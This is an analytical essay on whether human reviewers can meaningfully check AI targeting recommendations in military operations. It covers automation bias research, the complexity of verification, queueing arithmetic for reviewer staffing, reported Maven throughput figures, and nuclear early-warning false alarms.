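Some checks take far more work than others. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) rated tasks by how laborious it is to check the machine's output. *Bias through Verifiability* (Hondrich and Ruschemeier, 2023) describes the underlying measure as the number of steps in which a person must acquire, transform, interpret or use information. Comparing the truck with a clear photograph might take two steps, opening the picture and looking at it. Checking a radio intercept might take five, because the analyst has to find the report, look up the transmitter's position, convert it to the coordinates on the map, compare its time with that of the video, and decide whether the signal came from this truck. Each step takes effort, and a person who already has an answer on the screen may be tempted to skip some.

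Lyell and Coiera reviewed 40 papers from 1983 to 2015, six of them in health care. They found that people sometimes over-relied on automation even when they had only one task to do, typically when they had to diagnose a problem and the machine's answer was laborious to check. The prevailing view had been that this happens only when people have several tasks at once. The finding is an association across very different studies, though, and few tested whether people made significantly more errors with the machine than without it.

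*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) reports a later experiment that examined checking directly. In it, 120 medical students prescribed drugs for imaginary patients. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient, and students could find out why in a reference work built into the program. Each student worked with correct alerts, with wrong alerts and with none. The wrong alerts missed the dangerous drug and flagged a harmless one. The students knew that alerts could be wrong, and they had no time limit.

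The students still checked less when they had alerts. When they opened the reference work, they spent 34 per cent of their time in it without alerts, 27 per cent with wrong alerts and 18 per cent with correct alerts. Fewer students opened the entry for the dangerous drug when the software had failed to flag it than when they had no software. Those who skipped the entry missed the danger more often, but some who opened it missed the danger too. With wrong alerts, 46 per cent prescribed the dangerous drug despite having opened the right entry, compared with 35 per cent without alerts. A record of which evidence a reviewer opened can therefore show that a check was possible, but not that the reviewer took the evidence in.

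The experiment also varied how much students had to check. Simple cases involved three drugs, while complex ones involved eight and included more facts about the patient. The share of time spent in the reference work fell from 34 per cent in simple cases to 20 per cent in complex ones. Combined with the typical length of a case, these figures suggest about 18 seconds of reading per drug in simple cases and 8 seconds in complex ones. The estimate is rough because the lengths cover all cases, while the shares cover only those in which students opened the reference work. Yet students were just as likely to open the entry that mattered in complex cases. According to an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and colleagues, 2017), complexity also did not increase errors from over-reliance.

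When there was more to check, students checked each item less thoroughly, but they did not skip the important items more often. The experiment therefore only partly supports the claim that more steps lead to less checking. The alerts reduced checking even though the students were under no time pressure. Soldiers might behave differently from students with fictional patients, but an armed force cannot assume that its reviewers will use extra time to check.

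Checking less is sometimes reasonable. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, and Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera consider verifying every prescription impractical and undesirable. They advise clinicians to check when they suspect a problem or are prescribing an unfamiliar drug. A targeting staff could likewise spend less time checking a label if the only result would be a second look by a drone than if it may lead to a strike.

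### When more time would not help

If a reviewer has 20 seconds to check a four-minute drone video, the problem is a lack of time, which a later deadline or a shorter queue would solve.

Another reviewer may have the whole afternoon but lack the means to check the recommendation, because the program does not display the video or the reviewer lacks the clearance to watch it. This reviewer sees only the label and a confidence score, so more time with the same screen would not help. The ICRC reads Holland Michel's study as suggesting that users of complex systems may be willing to engage with an output but unable to, because they cannot see the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

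Hondrich and Ruschemeier argue that checking depends on the system, the user and the circumstances, including time, and that the weakest of these sets the limit. More time does not help if the evidence is hidden, and a tired analyst will check poorly even with a well-designed display. They infer this from studies that varied individual factors, and have not tested it directly. The factors also affect one another. A reviewer with an afternoon to spare can telephone the unit that holds the video, but one with 20 seconds cannot, so a lack of time may also take away the means to check. Designers who want fast approvals may also leave the evidence off the screen.

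Talbert describes a further failure he calls the *triage trap*, where software determines which options reach the commander. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already removed the other targets, and the commander can only approve or reject the one that remains.

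Filtering is not new, since human staffs have always kept most possible targets away from the commander. The commander can still refuse the single target on the screen. Talbert's article is an opinion piece and contains no measurements of how often the trap occurs. As an example of pressure to approve, he cites the Patriot crews who helped shoot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but concedes that those crews could see the contrary evidence and gave it too little weight.

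The harm that filtering does to checking depends on what the software removes. If it removes other targets, the reviewer can still establish that a truck is a launcher, but not that a more dangerous launcher is two valleys away, so a sound check may still lead to a poor decision. If it removes other interpretations of the same truck, such as a 30 per cent chance that it is a farm lorry, the reviewer loses evidence that might have led to a rejection. In either case, extra time helps only if the reviewer can access what the software discarded and has some reason to look at it. Filtering also saves time, so a force that displayed every alternative would lose some of the speed it wanted.

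### Three hard cases

*A reviewer agrees in ten seconds because the case is obvious.* Live video shows a truck in an open field raising its launch tubes and firing, and the reviewer recognises the launch and agrees. This is checking, because the reviewer would have refused if the video had shown a tractor. However, the check covers only what the video shows. If the truck were firing beside a farmhouse, ten seconds of video would not show who was inside. An apparently obvious case can also mislead, since a good decoy is designed to look like an obvious target. Talbert cites public accounts of Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from real weapons, though he notes that the details are limited. From outside, a skilled reviewer who agrees in ten seconds looks the same as one who approves everything. A commander could tell them apart by putting known errors in the queue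 and seeing who rejects them.

A reviewer who spends ten minutes rereading the machine's own summary may find a contradiction, such as a night-time sighting supported by a daylight photograph. But if the summary is consistent and false, rereading it will not expose the error and may make the reviewer more confident. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With it, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even in cases where they had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, the added confidence was unjustified. The clinicians were not rereading summaries, but their experience shows that a reviewer's increased confidence is poor evidence that they have checked a recommendation.

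Time spent is a poor measure as well. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with the help of software, recorded clicks and pages visited as well as time. In one task, people warned about system errors spent an average of 121 seconds on the second level of the data, against 234 seconds for people who were not warned. But the warned group spent longer on that level's detailed pages, 74 seconds against 48, and clicked more often. Each group had only about 30 people, and individuals varied widely, so the exact averages matter little. Still, a supervisor who looked only at total time would have rated the warned group as less careful, although it looked at more of the detail.

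*A second reviewer sees only the first one's approval.* The second reviewer can confirm that the right person signed the right form, but cannot check the target. Suppose each reviewer, working alone from the evidence, misses one wrong recommendation in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4 of every 100 wrong recommendations. If the second accepts whatever the first has approved, 20 will get through with two signatures on record. Two reviewers who both examine the evidence will usually miss between 4 and 20, because a blurred image or a convincing decoy can fool them both. The first reviewer may also be a machine. Talbert counts "The AI already checked that" among the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre, because the person who hears it may confirm that the software has run without examining the target.

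## How much time is left for checking

Reviewers need time to open the original video, find an independent report and wait to see who leaves a building, and the rest of the targeting cycle determines how much time they have. They may run short because of a deadline or because there are too many recommendations, and these two problems need different remedies. Adding a second reviewer roughly doubles the number of recommendations a team can check in an hour, but it doesn't give the team more time before an incoming missile hits.

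### Calculating the time available

For a deadline, the calculation is a subtraction:

*time left for checking = time until the deadline − (detection + machine analysis + communication + execution)*

Suppose a rocket launcher usually drives away ten minutes after it fires. Sensors need one minute to detect it, analysis takes two minutes, and passing the result to headquarters takes one. An artillery battery then needs three minutes to aim and hit the target, which leaves three minutes for the reviewer. Software that cuts the analysis to ten seconds raises the review time to almost five minutes. But if analysis still takes two minutes and the only available battery needs six, no time remains for review. The commander must then either authorise such attacks in advance or let the launcher go.

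Some of these steps can overlap. If two of the battery's three minutes go to aiming, and it aims while the analyst is still studying the video, the analyst gains two minutes. The deadline is an estimate, since the launcher's crew may leave after six minutes or stay for an hour.

For volume, the useful quantity is *occupancy*, the share of the reviewers' time that incoming work fills:

*occupancy = recommendations per hour × hours per check ÷ number of reviewers*

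The figures of 1,000 recommendations an hour and 20 reviewers recur in American accounts of Maven. With that workload and staffing, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one reviewer's time if nobody paused. If reviewers spent 70 per cent of their time checking, leaving the rest for messages, breaks and discussion, it would get about 50 seconds. A ten-minute check of each recommendation would need 167 reviewers working without pauses, or 239 spending 70 per cent of their time checking.

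These times are averages, and a sensible team would spend longer on hard cases than on easy ones. If the 20 reviewers work at 70 per cent occupancy and finish 950 easy cases in 30 seconds each, they have about seven minutes for each of the other 50. They must be able to tell within 30 seconds which cases are easy. The formula also assumes that one person does the whole check. If a lawyer must also examine every recommendation, the force needs a separate calculation for its lawyers.

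### Pressure from the situation and pressure from above

Reviewers may be short of time because of what the enemy does or because of what their own superiors demand. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call the shortage *inherent* when it comes from the situation itself and *induced* when superiors press people to keep up with the machine. Their example of an inherent shortage is a nuclear attack, in which a missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch. For an induced one they use press reports about Gaza, in which an Israeli source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Both kinds can affect a single decision or a whole queue:

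| | Inherent in the situation | Induced by orders or quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline pressure | A missile will land in a few minutes | A commander wants the target list by six o'clock |
| Volume pressure | An enemy launches hundreds of missiles and drones in a day | A headquarters sets a daily minimum of targets |

US Army leaders say a war in Europe could put pressure on their forces through the volume of both incoming weapons and enemy targets, according to Military Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* (2026). Brigadier General Steven Carpenter said his forces must be able to intercept 600 to 1,200 missiles and long-range attack drones every 24 hours, a number based on Russian attacks in Ukraine. He also wants them to develop, track and pass on at least 1,500 targets of their own in the same period. Carpenter said the target figure reflects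 a wish to dominate the enemy rather than just match its capabilities.

An induced target number may still have a good military reason. For instance, destroying launchers early leaves defenders with fewer missiles to intercept. But Carpenter controls his minimum, unlike the number of missiles an enemy launches, so he could lower it if reviewers were making too many mistakes.

The division is less clear than it looks in the table, because the formula also includes the number of reviewers, which a force chooses itself. If an army cuts its targeting staff in peacetime because software seems to make them unnecessary, it will have caused part of the time pressure that it later attributes to the enemy.

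### Where the figure of 1,000 an hour comes from

The 72-second calculation depends on a rate that many articles now report Maven already achieves, but the earlier sources describe an exercise and a goal.

In mid-2023 Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the XVIII Airborne Corps, wrote in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* about an exercise called "1,000 Decisions an hour". The corps had run it that June to make sure its data was ready for use. The organisers fed in thousands of detections from one area to stress the analysts, and two government agencies recorded the results to improve the software. Chabrier-Montijo does not report how many decisions the analysts reached.

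A year later Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, described the same exercise as a check-up on the algorithms every 90 days. In AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* (2024), he says that someone stands over an analyst while the software labels an object as a tank, and the analyst confirms the label. This kind of "decision" covers only whether a label in an image is right, not who else is nearby or whether a strike would be lawful, so an analyst might reasonably make it in a few seconds.

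Probasco reported in August 2024 that Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the US agency for satellite intelligence, said they were still "trying" to do so, according to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. Ten months later, The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) cited his speech for the claim that Maven was "currently able to make 1,000 targeting recommendations in an hour". It thus presented a goal as an existing ability, and replaced people's decisions with the machine's recommendations. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) stayed closer to the exercise and described the practice of sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe within an hour.

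None of these sources gives a measured rate, so the 72 seconds is the calculated time 20 reviewers would have if the Army reached its aim.

Other published rates are much lower. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. The table applies the formula to these rates, assuming 70 per cent occupancy and reviewers on duty around the clock.

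| Rate | Per hour | Time per check with 20 reviewers on duty | Reviewers on duty for a ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Army's aim of 1,000 decisions an hour | 1,000 | 50 seconds | 239 |
| Maven's reported capacity with language models, 5,000 a day | 208 | 4 minutes | 50 |
| The Army's minimum for Europe, 1,500 a day | 63 | 13 minutes | 15 |
| Average American strikes on Iran, about 340 a day | 14 | 59 minutes | 4 |

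On these figures, four people on duty at any time could have given each strike on Iran a ten-minute final check at the average rate, and ten could have done so on a day with 1,000 targets. If reviewers were hurried, the cause must have been something other than the number of strikes, perhaps too few qualified people or a much larger number of candidate targets that they had to examine and reject first. Ten minutes would also be far too short to answer some questions. If every strike required a four-hour watch on a building, about 57 people would have to be watching at any moment.

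Colonel Jeffrey Pickler, another officer quoted by Military Times, said that processing upwards of 1,500 targets a day is "beyond the human scope" and that the answer is AI and automation. He also described the work of finding those targets in data from all the Army's sensors, and his claim is plausible for that work. It is less plausible for the final check. By the same arithmetic as above, 15 reviewers could check 1,500 targets a day at ten minutes each. But if only one candidate in ten turned out to be a target, and each candidate needed a ten-minute check, the Army would need about 150 reviewers on duty.

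### Why queues grow steeply near full occupancy

Leaving reviewers idle for 30 per cent of their time allows for work that arrives unevenly. Chabrier-Montijo describes how a satellite passes over an area, algorithms process the images, and the detections then appear on the whole staff's screens. If recommendations arrived at regular intervals and every check took equally long, 20 reviewers could work at full occupancy without a queue.

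Suppose the 20 reviewers take 72 seconds per check and can therefore complete 1,000 an hour. A satellite pass then adds 300 recommendations to the usual flow. How long the backlog lasts depends on their spare capacity:

- At 700 arrivals an hour, they can clear 300 extra recommendations in one hour.
- At 900 arrivals an hour, they need three hours.
- At 990 arrivals an hour, they need 30 hours.
- At 1,000 arrivals an hour, they never catch up.

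Increasing arrivals from 900 to 990 adds only 10% to the work but uses up 90% of the spare capacity. Waiting times therefore rise slowly at first, then very fast as arrivals approach capacity.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait when cases arrive at random and checks vary in length. For one reviewer, the average wait is the average length of a check multiplied by occupancy ÷ (1 − occupancy), where occupancy is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If checks take a minute on average, the wait is a little over two minutes at 70 per cent occupancy, nine minutes at 90 per cent and 99 minutes at 99 per cent. Waits are much shorter when 20 reviewers share a single queue, because a case waits only if all of them are busy. In the same model, the average wait is then about one second at 70 per cent, 17 seconds at 90 per cent and almost five minutes at 99 per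 cent. A large team can therefore work closer to its limit than a single specialist can. If one lawyer checks everything the 20 reviewers pass on, the lawyer's occupancy matters more than theirs. All these waits are longer when cases arrive in batches.

A long queue also creates deadlines, because a truck may leave before anyone looks at its picture. Staff will then want to shorten the checks, which always reduces the queue. Cutting each check from 72 to 36 seconds halves the occupancy, and the queue soon disappears. A commander who monitors only the queue will think the staff are coping, although they may have stopped opening the video.

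### Experiments with busy operators

The queueing calculation assumes that people work equally well however busy they are. Experiments with operators of missiles and drones suggest they do not.

Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated systems, built a simulation in which a controller watches Tactical Tomahawk cruise missiles on a map and redirects them in flight as the battle changes. In one experiment, 42 US Navy personnel each worked alone, supervising 8, 12 or 16 missiles while also doing secondary tasks. Those with 16 missiles performed significantly worse and knew less about what was going on. The researchers concluded that performance falls once people are busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time.

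The experiment tested only three workloads, so it could show a decline somewhere between 12 and 16 missiles but not a precise threshold. Participants were also assigning missiles to targets, and did not have to check whether software had identified a target correctly. A planner can use 70 per cent as a reasonable starting point for a targeting staff, but nobody has established that reviewers of AI recommendations start to fail at that level.

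*Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports a later experiment in which 74 people supervised a mixed group of simulated unmanned vehicles. The busier the operators were, the longer vehicles waited because the operator had not yet turned to them, and this delay added to the time spent in the queue. People with many things to watch take longer to notice which one needs them, so a team can fall behind even when, by the formula, it has time to spare.

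These delays can greatly reduce the number of vehicles one person can handle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that earlier simulations had put that number anywhere from one to 12 aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell found that adding waiting times to the usual prediction lowered it by up to 67 per cent. The largest source of delay was operators losing track of the situation.

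They also examined a highly automated system that involved the operator only in exceptional cases. It should have removed most of the waiting, but the predicted capacity still fell by 36 per cent because operators needed time to understand what was happening. If people reviewing recommendations lost the same share of capacity, a team that could in theory complete 1,000 checks an hour would complete 640. Supervising aircraft differs from reviewing a list of separate cases, so the loss could be smaller or larger. Still, a force that calculates its staffing from the length of an undisturbed check will probably employ too few people.

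### Does faster analysis give people more time?

The main counter-argument is that AI relieves time pressure by gathering data, which leaves people more time to think. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who studies the war in Ukraine, told Military Times that AI would reduce soldiers' mental load because they would no longer have to track 600 objects on a screen by hand. Whitworth described new software that cut the time needed to write a request for satellite images from 60 minutes to five, so an analyst who doubts a label can request another image more quickly.

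The argument holds only if the software saves time that reviewers would otherwise have spent working or waiting. Checking its output must take less time than the software saves. Commanders must also let reviewers keep the saved time, a condition that depends less on technology than the other two.

Suppose ten analysts work eight hours a day and spend an hour on each target, 50 minutes gathering data and ten checking it. They complete 80 targets a day. New software then cuts the gathering to five minutes. If the commander still wants 80 targets a day, the analysts can spend 55 minutes checking each one. If they keep to ten-minute checks, they can complete 320. With 20-minute checks they can complete 192, so the commander can have both more targets and longer checks.

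Even if each check still takes ten minutes, the total number of errors rises as more targets are approved. If 2 per cent of approved targets are wrong, 80 targets a day would include one or two mistakes, and 320 would include about six. The staff could truthfully say that they had kept their standards, because each target would get as much scrutiny as before. Deciding whether the additional strikes are worth the additional mistakes takes military and moral judgement, not just an error rate.

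The public evidence suggests that armed forces use much of the time saved to process more targets. Manson's figures for Maven's capacity rose from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day, though they don't show how many it actually processed. GZERO Media reports her view that the ability to cross-check is eroding because the process moves so fast. She also describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is one journalist's account of one soldier, but Whitworth's speech is broadly consistent with it. He said that no part of targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, but named the time models take to produce results as the best measure of progress. He reported an 80 per cent improvement in that time and gave no error rate.

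Better evidence would show how many minutes reviewers spent on comparable targets, and what mistakes they found, before and after a force adopted the software. No armed force appears to have published this. The corps' exercises show that a force can use fast software and still review targets slowly. In January 2023 the corps completed its approval procedure for sensitive targets within two hours while using Maven, according to Chabrier-Montijo. That is fast for such a procedure, but a hundred times as long as 72 seconds.

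Planners may also act on a quickly produced report before anyone has checked it. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. CNN did not explain how the analyst had used AI or how the mistake came to light, so we cannot tell how much time the software saved.

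### Saving time in planning instead

The argument that software frees up time for checking is stronger where the software speeds up work other than judging targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make this argument about supplying ammunition to artillery units and planning air missions.

Artillery units now report their stocks and expected needs up to 72 hours ahead, but these reports are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. Logistics staff check them by hand, find out what each depot holds and write an order. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose that Maven continuously update a draft order, which a commander can review and send at any time. An error can be serious if a battery runs out of shells. But the commander can compare the draft with an actual count of shells, and can often correct a bad order with another delivery, whereas a strike on the wrong building is irreversible.

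They compare scheduling air missions to scheduling parcel deliveries. One of the two authors watched the slow planning cycle repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When a couple of dozen targets suddenly became more important, he had to wait three or four days to strike them, even though his staff had already prepared them. Faster scheduling would have shortened the wait without taking time from the people who had examined the targets.

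Faster allocation could make the checks more reliable, because the evidence would be more recent when the aircraft arrived. If allocation took three hours instead of 15, planners could use the other 12 to keep the target list open longer and recheck doubtful cases. A single database would also remove mismatches between different headquarters' versions of the list, which can lead to strikes on civilians or friendly troops.

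Commanders could instead use the 12 hours saved to shorten the cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list fewer staff, a faster process and more flexibility as the benefits for air planning. They expect human judgement to stay as good as it is now, but they do not propose reserving any of the saved time for it. The tools they describe do not exist yet, so there is no evidence of how a headquarters would use the time.

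### Nuclear early warning

Early warning of nuclear attack is a good test of whether checking the software takes up the time the software saves, because nobody can use the saved time for extra targets. Satellites and radars look for missile launches. Impact would follow in 30 minutes or less, and a government may have only minutes to judge an alarm before it must decide how to respond. Supporters of AI in these systems hope that it will recognise launches faster and with fewer errors, and so leave leaders more of that time.

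Amoroso and colleagues call this "the illusion of buying time". They argue that officers would have to verify the software's alarm because a mistake could start a nuclear war, and that verification may take as much time as the software saved, or more. If the software finished its analysis three minutes sooner but officers needed four extra minutes to verify the result, leaders would have one minute less than before.

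They give three reasons why officers would still need to verify alarms even if the system had been highly accurate in tests. A good average does not show whether a particular alarm is right. Machine-learning systems can also make mistakes on images that a person would interpret correctly. And because the systems' reasoning is hard to inspect, officers may need more time to find out what an alarm is based on.

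The rarity of nuclear attacks strengthens the case for checking alarms. Suppose a system gives a false alarm once every 30 years, and a real attack comes once every 300 years. Over a long period, ten of every 11 alarms would be false, so officers who trusted each alarm because the system rarely gave false ones would usually be wrong.

The saving might disappear, but this isn't certain, because Amoroso and colleagues give no timings for analysis or verification. Officers also have to verify alarms from older computers, so only the additional checking that AI requires reduces the saving. If a second sensor can confirm or contradict the alarm while the first analysis is still running, the check may add no time. Software that prevented some false alarms would also help, even if it saved no time on the others.

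The best-known false alarm happened in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. Keating suggests that people have someone like him in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. Petrov explained that the system had reported only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more. He also distrusted the system because it was new, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launch. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflected from clouds.

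Petrov had very little time, and he used evidence that did not come from the satellites. His case shows that a person can check an alarm within minutes if such evidence is available. It cannot show how often people succeed, because he is famous for having been right. He also said afterwards that he had not been certain. A few more minutes would have helped him mainly by allowing time for radar to detect any missiles coming over the horizon.

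## Automation bias and its opposite

Stanislav Petrov distrusted the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 partly because the system was new. Critics of military AI mostly fear the reverse, that officers will believe a machine when they should doubt it. Experiments have found evidence of both tendencies. In one simulation of drone strikes, people usually changed their answer when a robot randomly disagreed with them. In another study, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike based on a machine's information than on a human officer's.

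### Commission and omission errors

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in 1996 as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", a phrase that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) quote in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. A reviewer who uses this heuristic, or mental shortcut, accepts the label "rocket launcher" and stops looking at the truck.

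*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines two kinds of error that the bias leads to. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a farm lorry that the software has labelled a launcher. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example when the software misses a real launcher. A second review of every proposed target can catch commission errors but not omission errors.

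A wrong decision alone does not show that the person was biased. Suppose software identifies 95 of 100 launchers correctly, and an analyst working alone identifies 80 correctly. If she always follows the software, she makes five mistakes instead of 20. All five look like automation bias, but she would do worse by overruling the software unless she could tell which labels were wrong. *Calibrated reliance* means following the machine as often as its accuracy in that situation warrants. To show that the analyst relied on it too much, a researcher must know what other evidence she could have used and whether it should have changed her mind.

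### Similar behaviour with other causes

Several other habits can end in the same approval. The table applies them to an analyst reviewing the truck beside the farmhouse.

| Behaviour | What the analyst does | How it differs from automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Watches the video less closely because the software has worked well for weeks | It is a lapse in monitoring, and may lead to no wrong decision until the software fails |
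| Anchoring | Estimates that eight people are in the house after seeing the figure ten | Any number she saw first could have this effect, whatever its source |
| Justified trust | Follows a label that is more accurate than her own eye in these conditions | Her reliance matches the machine's accuracy |
| Obedience to procedure | Approves a label she doubts because the unit's rules treat it as sufficient | She does not believe the machine |
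| Algorithm aversion | Rejects a correct label and relies on her own, less accurate judgement | She relies on the machine too little |

Complacency is the hardest of these to separate from automation bias. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two overlap because in both, a person's attention moves away from the underlying evidence.

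Because of anchoring, an analyst starts from the software's label if she sees it first, but may cling to her own answer if she has to commit to one beforehand. Maven puts a yellow box around a truck before its user has formed any view. Three of the four main military experiments asked for the participant's own answer first, so they may understate how strongly a recommendation influences someone who sees it first.

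Researchers disagree about whether obeying an organisation's rules can count as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues list an organisation's rules and training among the causes of the bias, along with the user's own beliefs and the system's design. They give the example of the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 of its branch managers for theft and fraud because a faulty accounting system showed money missing. But they also quote a researcher who called the affair a failure of management. A later paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), defines automation bias more narrowly. On this view, if senior officers write standing procedures that require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, those officers are at fault. The narrower definition is more useful for choosing a remedy, since warning an analyst about her biases will not help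 if she would be punished for rejecting a target.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias in any single decision, but the same analyst can show both in one shift by accepting a wrong label and rejecting a correct one. If she becomes more suspicious of all labels, she will accept fewer wrong ones but reject more correct ones. To reduce both errors, she has to get better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. Aversion can also kill people, and military writers often cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although their combat system had not misidentified it.

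### The first experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known early test in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students fly a simple simulated aircraft, keeping it on course while watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer that told them when a gauge needed attention and what to do. The researchers told these students that the computer was very reliable but not perfect and that the gauges were always right, so the students could check the computer by looking at the gauges.

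The computer failed to announce a few events. Students who had the computer noticed only 59 per cent of these, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no computer and had to watch the gauges themselves. The computer also gave some wrong instructions, which students followed about 65 per cent of the time even though the gauges contradicted the computer. The first result is more informative because the group without the computer shows that the events were easy to notice. The second result has no such comparison, since that group never received wrong instructions.

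The students were not pilots and had little at stake. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a more realistic simulator. Despite their professional experience, the pilots also missed about half of the failures that the automation did not report.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies, mostly in medicine, in *Automation bias* (2012). They combined results from the few studies where this was possible and found that people given wrong advice were 26 per cent more likely to make a wrong decision than people given no advice. If ten of 100 doctors would make a mistake without advice, wrong advice would raise the number to between 12 and 13. This effect is much smaller than the one in the flight simulator, so the size of automation bias evidently depends a great deal on the task.

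### When a more accurate machine lets more errors through

Better software makes fewer mistakes, but people may also catch a smaller share of them. The number that gets through is a product:

*errors approved = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that reviewers miss*

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Reviewers who know it is unreliable check everything carefully and miss one error in ten, so they approve ten wrong targets. An improved version makes only 40 errors in 1,000 recommendations. If the reviewers now trust it enough to miss half of them, they approve 20 wrong targets, twice as many as before. If they missed only one error in five, they would approve eight, fewer than with the old version. The new version leads to more wrong approvals only if the share of errors that reviewers miss rises by a larger factor than the number of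 errors falls.

That share can rise because checking an accurate machine is unrewarding. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and each check takes ten minutes, a reviewer who never misses an error finds one every 100 minutes on average. If one in 200 is wrong, finding an error takes more than 33 hours. A reviewer who has checked for a week without finding one has reason to think checking is pointless, and gets little practice in recognising errors. The checking is still worthwhile, because a strike on the wrong house does far more harm than the loss of 33 hours of an analyst's time.

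The experimental support for this argument is narrower than writers sometimes imply. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy increases automation bias, citing a finding in Lyell and Coiera's review that people made more such errors with software that was constantly very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied between high and low. But the two kinds of software differed in constancy as well as in average accuracy. In a 1993 flight-simulation experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people were much worse at noticing failures when reliability stayed the same than when it changed from one period to the next. Constant reliability may therefore contribute as much as high accuracy to people's failure to check. That difference disappeared when monitoring the machine was people's only task, although Lyell and Coiera's review found that over-reliance can occur with a single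 task as well.

### Does knowing about AI protect people?

Horowitz and Kahn suspected that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while those who know nothing are wary and experts are balanced. To test this, they surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised five times, then judged ten more aircraft. In most of these ten rounds, they received advice after answering and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

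People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

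The curve fits their theory, but a change of answer is not necessarily a mistake. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to follow a well-tested machine's advice. The most knowledgeable people also changed their answers less often than the least knowledgeable, whom Horowitz and Kahn describe as averse to AI. The rates of change alone therefore cannot show that one group was averse and the other balanced. Whether the changes were correct is better evidence. Among people who had done poorly in practice, changes made on an AI's advice were right about half the time for those with little background in AI and nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with the most.

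In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main analysis they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer themselves from the picture.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
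| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Modelled rate in rounds where the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

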